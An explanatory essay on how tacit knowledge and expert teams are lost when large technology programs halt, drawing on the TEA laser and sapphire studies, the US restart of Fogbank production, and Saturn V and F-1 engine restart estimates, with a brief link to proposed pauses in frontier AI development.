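# Loss of tacit knowledge and expert teams when technology programs are halted

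## What a technology program knows and where the knowledge is kept

When a government or a company halts a large technology program, the staff retire or take other jobs, the plant closes or turns to other work, and the suppliers stop making the parts. Some of the program's capability is lost, often including knowledge that nobody thought to write down. Anyone who wants the product again years later has to find out whether the program can be restarted and how much that would cost.

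Much of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons and spaceflight, where states built very large organizations and then stopped some of them for decades. The United States had to relearn how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank after closing the plant that produced it. Some people now want companies or states to stop building more capable AI systems for a time, and it matters to that proposal whether a stop would destroy the ability to build them or leave it recoverable.

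### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The unwritten part of know-how is usually called tacit knowledge, a name that comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi attributed this to the way attention works. A skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the small movements that make it up. If she turns her full attention to the movements, the performance fails, as it does for a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball.

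An observer can identify some parts of a skill through motion studies, which Polanyi agreed help in training. But instruction can never fully teach how to combine the parts, so even a learner who has mastered every one must work that out himself. The lists of symptoms in medical textbooks, for example, are useless to students until they have applied them at the bedside.

The sociologists of technology MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped for long enough, a state would partly have to reinvent it. Their definition of tacit knowledge is better suited to large programs. They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store, copy and pass on through documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated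 explicitly" (quoted in Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*).

A manager who expects a halt can record interviews with staff to capture procedures that nobody has bothered to write down. When nobody is able to put a procedure into words, interviews won't capture it, and the only way to keep the skill is to keep people practising it.

### How laboratories learned to build the TEA laser

A well-known study of the difference concerns the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, a small gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first got working early in 1968. It stayed secret until 1970, and then laboratories in several countries tried to build their own. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, much of it for items that any laser laboratory already owned, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.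 So if a competent physicist failed, money and scale were unlikely to be the reason.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser spread between laboratories. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking at each for the names of others. To check that he had missed none, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, and he found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain, and compared where each group had got its information with whether it had a working laser. There was little room for argument about whether a laser worked, because a good one, as he recalled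 much later, could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories in his study learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone working elsewhere temporarily. He also heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

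Rivalry explains some of this. Smaller laboratories were afraid that better-equipped ones would take their ideas, and a host might answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that authors publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it.

Even people who wanted to help failed to, because they did not know which features of their own laser mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), an interview with Collins, gives an example. A physicist working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change of current) was too high and the laser would not work. Physicists who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor up near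 the electrode, and they built one like it.

Overstating the precision required also caused problems. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. However, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

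Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins himself thought the case unusually favourable to his thesis. The field was new, so the physicists had not picked up its skills as students, and it was experimental, so skill showed in visible hardware. He also did not claim that it was impossible to build the laser from the literature. People can reinvent a device without any contact, and he noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one had been at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

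The study also covers only copying between laboratories that existed at the same time, a limit that matters more for halted programs. A team that restarts an old program has to copy its own organization's past work. This is easier because no competitor is hiding the drawings and the team knows the technology once worked, but harder because there may be no working example to visit and nobody left to ask.

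A second case shows that the gap can last for years even when the experts are alive and willing to help. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows attempts to repeat a measurement made at Moscow State University. For about 20 years, a group there had reported that vibrating sapphire crystals had a quality factor (a measure of how slowly the ringing dies away) of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none got above about 50 million. Then the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, a Moscow physicist twice spent a week or so in Glasgow, and in June 1999 they passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The delay came partly from missing skill and partly from some doubts among Western physicists about the Russian results, and the visits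 resolved both.

In the same article Collins sorted the knowledge that passes by personal contact into five kinds:

- tricks of the trade that people conceal, or that journals have no space to print;
- details that go unmentioned because expert and novice are each watching different variables;
- things one can only point at, demonstrate or let the other person feel;
- habits that matter although neither party realizes it, so that a visitor picks them up without noticing;
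- abilities, such as forming a sentence in one's native language, that people exercise without knowing how.

In an exit interview, a retiring engineer can reveal a trick she has kept to herself, but she cannot report a habit whose importance she has never noticed. Keeping the wire short in the TEA laser seems to have been such a habit. Collins adds that as a science advances, its practitioners come to recognize such habits and can then write them down.

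### Where a program keeps its capability

A technology program keeps some of its knowledge in individual people. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes the early cyclotrons, machines for accelerating particles. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about them, yet builders elsewhere often failed without the help of one of Lawrence's students. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure the project succeeded. A program loses this knowledge when people retire, die or move to other work.

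A team also knows things that no single member knows, such as whose worries to take seriously and who does what when a test goes wrong. In the week of the successful sapphire measurement, the visitor from Moscow and his Glasgow hosts spent 90 hours in the laboratory, and the Glasgow leader told Collins that they "hardly needed to exchange words". A team loses this understanding when its members disperse, even if they all remain physicists.

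Documents hold the explicit part of a program's knowledge, such as drawings, formulas, procedures, data and code. Collins reports that the Canadian laboratories that licensed the TEA laser to manufacturers supplied engineers' drawings and then continuing consultancy, which suggests that the drawings were not enough. Organizations lose documents by throwing them out, and the documents they keep can outlast everyone who understood them.

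A restart team can measure surviving products and take them apart, but this helps less than one might expect. One British group built a laser that, as far as its members could see, exactly copied one that worked elsewhere. Theirs did not work, and they gave up without being able to explain why. The Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of suspending a piece of sapphire that the Moscow visitor had left behind. He then looked in his old notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. Owners also lose surviving products by scrapping them, using them up or letting them decay.

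Some skill is built into tools and plants. When PCR, a method for copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later sold the method as a machine, and as Dennis points out, a laboratory now needs only training on the machine it has. Building skill into equipment makes a capability easier to spread, but it also shifts dependence from people to the equipment. If the owner closes the plant and disposes of its machines, that skill is lost, and there may be no technician left who remembers how to do the job by hand.

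A program also depends on knowledge held by outside suppliers. Collins describes an unusually thorough article on the TEA laser that gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers for the electronics and the laser body. A part number is enough to obtain a part only while the manufacturer still makes it, and the manufacturer may drop the part or close if orders stop.

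These stores can partly replace one another. Experienced people can redraw a lost drawing, and a good set of drawings shortens the training of new people. A long halt is dangerous mainly because it depletes several stores at once.

### Four questions inside the word "irreversible"

Such a loss can be more or less irreversible. Dennis, writing about states that try to build nuclear weapons for the first time, argues that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop such a program, but makes early failures more common and adds expense and delay. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of that system unravels.

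Harder in what sense, though? At least four separate questions hide in the word:

1. Can anyone make the same product again, to the same specification? This would be an exact rebuild.
2. Can anyone restore the function, perhaps with a substitute, meaning a different product that does the old one's job?
3. What is the restart cost, that is, how much time and money would it take beyond what continued operation would have needed?
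4. Would the organization or country that stopped be the one to do it?

The answers can differ within a single case. The British defence laboratory in the TEA laser study perfected a distinctive and quite successful design of its own, so it had a laser that served the same function but was not the same product. Another British laboratory failed to build a laser and bought one from a Canadian firm, which gave it a working laser but left the skill of building one in Canada. Others did repeat the sapphire measurement, after about 20 years.

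People who disagree about lost technologies are often answering different questions on this list. An engineer who says a country "can't" make an old engine any more may mean that an exact rebuild would be far too expensive. A person who replies that the physics is in every textbook is saying that someone could eventually restore the engine's function, and both may be right. A firm can also lose a capability permanently even if others recover it within a year.

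### Frontier AI models and pauses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Such a model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which a comparatively short program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers start with arbitrary weights and carry out a training run, a long computation on many specialized chips that gradually adjusts the weights to fit a body of data. Anyone with the finished file and suitable hardware can run the model, even without the people who trained it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

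A pause is a deliberate halt by one or more companies or states to the development of more capable frontier AI. It does not have to include switching off existing models.

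## How the United States remade Fogbank after closing its plant

During the 1980s the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced Fogbank for some American nuclear warheads. The government keeps nearly everything about the material secret, but part of its manufacturing history is public because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the attempt to make it again. GAO's report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), covers two refurbishment programs run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads.

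Y-12 stopped making Fogbank and dismantled the plant, but sources disagree about when. *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, dates the closure to 1989, after Y-12 finished the last of the W76 warheads that used the material. GAO says operations ended in the 1990s, and NNSA has said the decision to stop production and dismantle the plant came in the early 1990s. Production may have ended in 1989, with the formal decision following a few years later. Either way, around ten years passed before anyone decided to make Fogbank again, and around 15 before a new plant started up.

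In 2000, NNSA decided to make new Fogbank for refurbishing the W76, a warhead the Navy carries on submarines. The United States had ended underground nuclear testing in 1992 and stopped developing untested designs, so it was refurbishing old warheads to last another 20 to 30 years.

### The plan of 2000

At the start of the W76 program, NNSA listed Fogbank among its highest risks, and GAO gives three reasons. The material was difficult to make. Its makers had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood production had since retired or left. The production buildings were also gone, except for a small pilot plant with a few machines that had made test quantities.

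NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process before full production. Staff would practise in the pilot plant during construction. NNSA would also look into an alternative material that was easier to make, in case the effort to remake Fogbank failed.

NNSA gave up the idea of replacing Fogbank with another material almost at once. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was responsible for the nuclear part of the W76, did not yet have computer models good enough to show that another material would behave exactly like Fogbank. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because warheads containing it had worked in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

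The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to the W87 and another program that had higher priority. In 2004, managers saw that the new plant would be late and paid for more pilot work. Staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, and they adjusted the process. But they did less pilot work than NNSA had planned.

The new plant was supposed to start in March 2005. The project's managers had chosen that date first, then worked backwards to schedule design, construction and testing, with no allowance for delay. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing plant for 30 years, so hardly anyone there had recent experience managing such a project. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify operators and calibrate the instruments. It also disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. Late in the project, NNSA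 told it to follow stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather.

The W76 program manager could do little about this because Y-12 ran the construction and reported to a site office outside his authority. When the March 2005 date passed, he took the problem to NNSA headquarters, which did not resolve it. The plant started about a year late, which used up half of the two years set aside for relearning.

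### From the bad batches to the first warhead

In March 2007 NNSA found that the final batches of Fogbank had problems. The first refurbished W76 was due in September, so NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. The effort missed the deadline, and NNSA postponed the first warhead to September 2008.

Meanwhile, NNSA returned to the idea of using an alternative material. Computer models had improved since 2001, and Los Alamos expected to be able to certify one by the end of 2009. Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, had no W76s to put together, and NNSA paid to keep the plant ready.

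NNSA later announced that Y-12 had usable Fogbank by spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). In August 2008, federal officials confirmed that Y-12 had finished its first set of refurbished W76 parts. They still would not say what had gone wrong, as Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) noted. NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead that September.

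The Navy had meant to begin swapping old warheads for refurbished ones in April 2008. Because of the delay, it had to replace ageing parts in the old ones. NNSA kept its original end date by planning to build more warheads each year, which GAO thought left little room for further mistakes.

Fogbank caused a delay of one year, from September 2007 to September 2008, but some later reports blame it for more. In February 2009 NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead into the stockpile, but by late May the Los Angeles Times was reporting that none had been delivered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation discussed this contradiction in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009). Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, traced that hold-up to a different component, the arming, fuzing and firing system, and called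 it relatively minor.

### The impurity nobody had recorded

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains why the batches failed. According to TWZ's summary, most of the people who had run the original process were no longer available, so staff reconstructed it from historical records and set it up in a plant that met modern health and safety standards. The new process gave a purer product than the old one, and the purer product did not work properly.

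The old purification process had always left some of one impurity behind. A later stage depended on that impurity, but nobody had documented this, and nobody had tested for the impurity or controlled it. The new plant used cleaning methods that did not exist in the 1980s, according to Desmond (2016) in *Chasing Fogbank*, an editor's column in a magazine for software developers. The new purification process removed more of the impurity, which spoiled the material.

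Better records would probably not have prevented this. People write down what they believe matters, and as far as the original makers knew, the impurity was just something their purification failed to remove. Even with complete and accurate procedures, a new team that followed every step but used cleaner ingredients would still have made bad Fogbank. For the same reason, a retired operator would not have thought to warn anyone against purifying the material too well.

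Analysing surviving Fogbank would have helped only up to a point. A chemist might have found the impurity, but she would naturally have taken it for a defect. Someone had to make Fogbank without the impurity and see what happened to learn that it was useful.

This resembles the unnoticed habits that Collins found in laboratories, but Fogbank is a more extreme case because there was no expert to visit and the "habit" was largely in the equipment. The United States lost a plant that happened to leave enough of the impurity in. Saying that the country forgot about the impurity is a little misleading, since nobody seems to have known about it.

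Even with continued production, Y-12 might have modernized its cleaning methods in the 1990s and started making bad batches. But its engineers would then have had one recent change to investigate and recent good material to compare with the bad. The restart team had a new building, equipment, staff and safety rules all at once, so the cleaning method was one of many possible causes. The bad batches also resembled failures that the original scientists had noted, which suggests that the old plant sometimes had the same problem and nobody found the cause.

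Once the investigators understood the impurity, they worked out how much of it the process needed, and the plant began to add it in a separate step and monitor it. In this respect, NNSA came to know more about Fogbank than the original makers had. NNSA has said that the new material is "as good as, if not better than" the old, but nobody outside the weapons complex can check that. The account of the impurity comes from a single article from a laboratory that was involved, and GAO's public report does not mention an impurity. However, the article describes an embarrassing mistake in some detail, and it fits what GAO wrote about the pilot plant, where small differences in technique had also affected quality.

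### What the $69 million paid for

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, which it divided as follows:

| What NNSA paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing an alternative material | $23 million |
| Keeping Pantex on standby in fiscal year 2008 | $24 million |

Less than a third of the money went to fixing the process for making Fogbank. The alternative material was a backup. By August 2009, NNSA had no plan to use it in the W76 but was still working to certify it in case of future problems. Some sources give a total of $92 million, but that figure counts the $23 million for the alternative twice.

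The Pantex cost is the most interesting of the three for anyone planning a halt, because Pantex had lost no knowledge and was only waiting for parts. NNSA still paid $24 million for the year, partly to maintain the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads. GAO does not say how much went to maintaining those skills and how much to other costs of staying ready.

The overrun was small compared with the whole program. The $69 million was about 2.2% of NNSA's fiscal year 2009 cost baseline for the W76 refurbishment, which was $3,137 million. However, the baseline changed widely from year to year, from about $2.1 billion in 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006, because NNSA kept changing how many warheads it planned to refurbish and which costs it counted. For one year, it included a share of the cost of the forklift operators who unload trucks for every weapon.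 The overrun was between 1% and 3% of the baseline, depending on the year used.

The $69 million does not include the new plant, since none of the three items is construction. The $3.1 billion may not include it either, because GAO notes that the 2004 baseline left out construction costs but does not say whether the 2009 one did. Press reports conflict on what the plant cost. The FAS blog post *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) points to two figures, $50 million and $23 million. The lower figure matches GAO's for the alternative material, so a reporter may have confused the two costs.

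The $69 million is only the amount by which the restart exceeded its plan, which already allowed for a new plant and two years of practice. To find the net cost of closing the old plant, one would add the planned spending to the $69 million, then subtract what it would have cost to keep that plant open, with few or no orders, for about 15 years. No public source gives the cost of keeping it open. But if one year of standby at Pantex cost $24 million, 15 years at the same rate would have cost $360 million. Pantex does different work, and a small Fogbank line might have been much cheaper to keep going, so the comparison is rough. Still, closing the plant and relearning the process later quite possibly cost less than staying in practice would have.

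The time lost is also hard to measure. The refurbished warhead was one year late, but eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank and the first usable material. For a country that needed the material quickly, the eight years would have mattered far more than the $69 million.

### The argument over what went wrong

By 2009 people were citing Fogbank in the debate over whether to refurbish old warheads or replace them. Some supporters of a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, argued that refurbishment could not work indefinitely because materials would change and skilled workers would leave. Fogbank seemed to prove them right. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the pro-disarmament group NukeWatch, recalls this argument and disagrees, saying that existing programs were enough to keep the old warheads reliable. Opponents of new warheads therefore had a reason to blame bad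 management for what happened with Fogbank, and NNSA had its own reasons to play down both explanations.

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", and blamed the missing records and departed staff. But most of its criticism concerns the late plant, the dispute over safety rules, the underused pilot plant and the abandoned alternative. GAO concluded that NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost if it had carried out its own plan properly.

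In December 2008, NNSA told GAO that it generally agreed with the report and acknowledged that its funding priorities had kept it from carrying out one weapon's risk plan in full. In August 2009, days after a critical article in the Washington Post, it published a set of questions and answers that was less conciliatory. NNSA wrote that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it", according to the text reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It said that any new plant for a technically complex material runs into similar problems, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made the job harder.

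NNSA had not lost the recipe in the ordinary sense, because the restart team had enough on paper to rebuild a process. But that process produced unusable material for about two years, so having the recipe was not the same as being able to make Fogbank. One of NNSA's own laboratories also used the words "lost knowledge" in the title of its article, which is awkward for NNSA.

Arms control analysts blamed managers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's findings as a case of "poor planning and managerial incompetence", and Lewis thought NNSA had managed Fogbank production badly. NukeWatch went further and took the Los Alamos article to show that NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. But emphasis alone was not enough. Code Blue gave Fogbank plenty of it in 2007 and still missed its deadline, because the engineers did not yet know what was wrong.

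The dates support the milder version of the criticism. NNSA had estimated that relearning the process would take two years. The plant started in roughly spring 2006, about a year after the planned date of March 2005, and was producing usable material by spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took almost exactly as long as planned, although it required a crash effort. Had the plant opened on time and the work gone at the same pace, Y-12 would have had good Fogbank in spring 2007, just about in time for the original September date. GAO also observed that the year lost on the plant almost exactly matched the year lost on the program.

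It seems that the closure made a long period of relearning necessary, and bad management then turned it into a delay. If most of the damage from a halt comes from lost knowledge, an organization should worry about how long the halt lasts and how many of its experts leave. Keeping some of them working should be worthwhile, since records alone would not have been enough to remake Fogbank. If most of the damage comes from management, a halt is fairly easy to reverse, provided the restart has a realistic schedule, a working pilot plant and someone in charge of the whole job. Under NNSA's own explanation, a halt would be even easier to reverse, because a restart would be little harder than opening any other complicated plant.

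That last claim is difficult to test against NNSA's other projects. GAO later reported that NNSA had not acted on two of its most relevant recommendations, to set realistic schedules and to coordinate the construction of new plants with the programs that need them. It also found continuing trouble with plants for nearly every kind of warhead material and component, including the plutonium cores known as pits. NNSA may struggle to build plants whether or not there has been a halt, but these projects can't settle the question because several are themselves restarts. For example, a GAO official told Congress in March 2020, in testimony quoted by TWZ, that future warheads would need some explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

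### When a substitute is good enough

NNSA could have avoided some of this risk by developing the alternative material from the start. GAO criticized it for waiting until 2007, and in hindsight the criticism looks fair. But a substitute was useful only if the Navy accepted that it would do Fogbank's job. With nuclear testing over, the Navy could not test a new material the way the country had tested Fogbank, and Los Alamos could not convincingly vouch for one until computer models improved. Remaking Fogbank looked safer, although its makers understood it less well than they thought.

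The other program in GAO's report, the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, shows that substitutes can fail too. NNSA planned to reuse a material that it no longer manufactured. Tests showed that the old material did not work properly under certain conditions, so NNSA tried to develop a better one. This added $11 million to the cost, and the new material never met the requirements.

The program was rescued in two steps. The military reviewed the 1960s requirement behind those tests and decided it was no longer necessary, which made the old material acceptable. NNSA then took the quantity it needed from other B61s that were being scrapped. Neither step restored the ability to make the material. They worked because old bombs were available to take apart, and because the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the stockpile, had cut the number of B61s to be refurbished by about two-thirds.

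## Why the Saturn V could not simply be built again

The United States eventually made Fogbank again after deciding it needed it, but it has never ordered another Saturn V, so nobody knows exactly what rebuilding one would take. The evidence comes from the parts of the job that engineers have priced or tried.

The Saturn V was the 363-foot, three-stage rocket that sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Its first stage had five F-1 engines, made by the California company Rocketdyne, which burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. *Blast from the Past* (Pearlman, 2013) reports that 65 of these engines flew on 13 rockets between 1967 and 1973, and that 40 years later no country had developed a more powerful liquid-fuelled engine with a single combustion chamber.

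In August 1968, almost a year before the first Moon landing, NASA decided to stop production at the 15 Saturn V rockets it had already ordered. It formally suspended production in January 1970, and the tooling was gone by the mid-1970s.

### What happened to the blueprints

According to a popular story, NASA lost or destroyed the Saturn V plans. The planetary scientist John S. Lewis wrote in a 1996 book that he had looked for them without success and that they had "evidently been 'lost'". Some people who believe the Moon landings were faked claimed that NASA had destroyed the plans to hide the fact that the rocket never worked.

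Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* lists the Saturn V documents and rockets that survive. NASA said in 2000 that it had the blueprints on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The federal archives near Atlanta hold another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents. Three complete rockets are on public display.

Rocketdyne also tried to preserve what it knew about the F-1. Its F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program filled twenty volumes on subjects such as valves, injectors and engine assembly. Staff tape-recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built the engine, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned.

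Even so, The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* calls the story of the lost blueprints partly true. None of the five archives visited for the article, including Marshall's, had anything close to a complete set of technical documents. The records near Atlanta run to hundreds of thousands of pages but have considerable gaps.

No complete set of Saturn V paperwork ever existed. Much of it belonged to the contractors, who had to keep it after their work ended only if their contracts required it. The companies that built the first and second stages did not share their documents with each other, and NASA did not collect everything when the program closed.

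This does not necessarily contradict what NASA said in 2000. Building a rocket takes far more paperwork than drawings, including calculations, material specifications and assembly instructions. NASA could have most of the drawings on microfilm and still lack much of the rest. The claim that NASA lost the blueprints is therefore wrong about the drawings, but roughly right about the full set of documents a factory would need.

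### What the drawings left out

Even if a complete set of drawings had survived, a factory would still have needed people with the right skills. Day's *A mighty thunderous silence* describes the F-1 as essentially hand-crafted, with a skilled welder joining many of the parts. A drawing shows where two parts meet, but a person cannot learn to make the weld from it alone. Since then, manufacturers have turned to computer-controlled machines and newer methods such as friction stir welding, which joins metal without melting it. Engineers now prefer to cast a few large pieces and avoid welds where they can, so new welders have less reason to learn the older techniques.

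The finished engines may also have differed from their drawings. When NASA took one apart in 2012, it wanted a digital record of the engine as built, to capture how it differed from the drawings, according to 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine*. This is weak evidence because it is a scanning company's account of its own work, and it doesn't specify how large the differences were. But hand-built machines often depart from their drawings, as workers adjust parts to fit. Rocketdyne's interviews could have recorded the adjustments that workers knew about, but not something nobody had noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank.

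The rocket's makers also needed equipment that existed only for this job, such as frames big enough to hold fuel tanks ten metres across. This equipment took up space that contractors could use for other work, so they scrapped it, either at once or after storing it for a while. A restart team would have to design the tools, with their own set of drawings, and build them before it could build any rockets.

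Materials and suppliers posed another problem. Rocketdyne studied how to restart production of the F-1A, an uprated version of the F-1, and of the J-2S, a later version of the Saturn V's upper-stage engine. According to Rocketdyne's *Advanced Transportation System Studies* (2000), the company paid special attention to obsolete materials, new manufacturing processes, and changes in workplace safety and environmental rules. Any of these could force a change to a part even if its drawing was good. For the J-2S, Rocketdyne also had to check whether suppliers could still provide the items it purchased.

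Someone also has to know how the whole rocket fits together. Boeing built the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas Aircraft the third, while IBM built the instrument ring that guided it. Vice's *Saturn V Got Us To the Moon, and Then Disappeared* argues that only a handful of engineers at Marshall understood the complete vehicle, and that the rocket is gone mostly because those engineers are gone. The article acknowledges that this is speculation. The division of work is well documented, but it seems unlikely that so few people understood a rocket that NASA had assembled and launched 13 times. Still, a contractor's records of its own stage would not contain much about how the whole rocket fit together.

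Even a team with all the documents would probably not want to follow them. Engineers today would redraw the parts on computers and use lighter alloys and more accurate machines. The Space Review concludes that the original plans would not be very useful for such a redesign.

An exact rebuild would therefore mean restoring much of the 1960s industry that supported the rocket. Modernizing would be cheaper, but after Fogbank nobody could assume that a changed material or process was harmless without testing it. Either way, the country would pay for a development program, though one that started from a design known to work.

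### Rocketdyne's price for restarting the F-1

In 1992, Rocketdyne estimated the cost of putting the F-1A back into production. NASA had been considering the engine for the Space Exploration Initiative, a plan to send astronauts back to the Moon and then to Mars. The F-1A had about a fifth more thrust than the F-1 (8 million newtons instead of 6.7 million), and Rocketdyne had already demonstrated the changes on two engines.

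Rocketdyne began by surveying its engineering, quality and manufacturing staff. Nineteen years after the F-1's last flight, it found 248 employees with experience of the engine, plus 76 retired people who would come back if asked. Presumably so many had stayed because the company had gone on making other large engines, including those of the space shuttle.

The company also pointed out that production can resume after a long gap. It had restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines in 1989, after a break that began in 1968.

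Rocketdyne estimated that reopening the engine production line would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. Each production engine would then cost $15 million, provided NASA ordered at least 40 and took 10 to 12 a year. Since each Saturn V used five of these engines, the minimum order would supply eight rockets, at a rate of about two a year.

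Developing the F-1 originally took eight years and cost $1.77 billion in the same dollars, so Rocketdyne expected to recover the engine for about 18% of that cost. If the estimate was even roughly right, most of the investment in the engine was still useful after two decades without production.

The $315 million estimate may well have been too low. It apparently left out the special test stands for the F-1, and Rocketdyne had a reason to be optimistic because it stood to win the work. The estimate also covered only the engine, whose makers had done the most to preserve what they knew. It is therefore a poor guide to the cost of building the stages and tanks or assembling the rocket. NASA never placed an order, so nobody found out how accurate the estimate was.

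The companion study of the J-2S was also encouraging. According to *Advanced transportation system studies, technical area 3*, Rocketdyne was confident that it could resume production at reasonable cost and on a reasonable schedule. Years later the company, by then called Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, claimed to be the only one that had returned a Saturn-era engine to production, Spaceflight Now reported. It was referring to the J-2X, which was a new and more powerful engine based on the old one, not an exact rebuild.

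The price of each F-1A also depended heavily on demand. Restarting production would add about $8 million to the price of each engine if NASA bought 40, but more than $30 million if it bought only ten. The engines themselves would probably cost more in the smaller order as well. A country that rarely launches giant rockets will therefore face a high restart cost per engine, however well the factory has kept its records.

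That was still the difficulty in 2006, when NASA was choosing engines for another lunar program. The Space Review estimated that restarting the F-1A would cost about $445 million in 2005 dollars and that each engine would cost $21 million. A simplified, disposable version of the shuttle engine would have cost perhaps $40 million and produced less than a quarter of the thrust. But a third engine, the RS-68, needed no restart because it was already in production for another rocket with other customers. By then, Rocketdyne also had far fewer people with F-1 experience than in 1992.

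### The engines that NASA took apart

NASA returned to the F-1 in 2012 while planning the Space Launch System (SLS), a new heavy rocket. Engineers at Marshall, most of them too young to have seen an F-1 fly, got out the drawings and data packages and studied an engine stored there.

With help from the scanning company, the team first measured the outside of the engine, then took it apart and scanned each of more than 400 major parts separately. They needed new tools to take the engine apart, which they made from the scans, according to NASA (2015). After four months they had a complete computer model of the engine. Gradl and Black presented the scanning work at an industry meeting that August (*Resurrecting the F-1*, 2012).

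The engineers then chose one component to run, the gas generator. It burns some of the engine's propellant to drive a turbine, which powers the pump that feeds the main combustion chamber. The gas generator was small enough to test at Marshall, and engine designers often start with it because it helps determine the size of the rest of the engine. The team removed one from the engine at Marshall and another from an almost pristine engine at the Smithsonian's air and space museum. They cleaned and scanned the parts, and used a laser to print a few new ones in metal.

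On 10 January 2013, NASA engineers fired the gas generator from an F-1 engine for 20 seconds. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013) describes a plan for ten tests, and the team ran 11, according to Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*. Modern instruments recorded the performance and stability of the combustion, including data that nobody had collected in the 1960s. The engineers also learned which parts they could make more cheaply with newer methods. NASA later tested a similar gas generator with 3D-printed parts on the same stand and compared it with the vintage one.

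The tests also gave the staff practice. NASA and its usual contractors had spent decades working on hydrogen-burning engines, such as the shuttle's, and the youngest engineers had little experience with kerosene. An SLS manager quoted in NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* said that such hands-on work helped make the engineers "smart buyers" of what industry sold.

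This is good evidence that newcomers with drawings, surviving hardware and modern instruments can quickly come to understand an old machine, but much weaker evidence that they could have built one. The team refurbished an original gas generator, so it did not have to manufacture a complete new one by the old methods. Nobody fired a complete F-1, and the gas generator produces only about 31,000 pounds of thrust, around 2% of the whole engine's 1.5 million pounds.

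### How the F-1B would have changed the design

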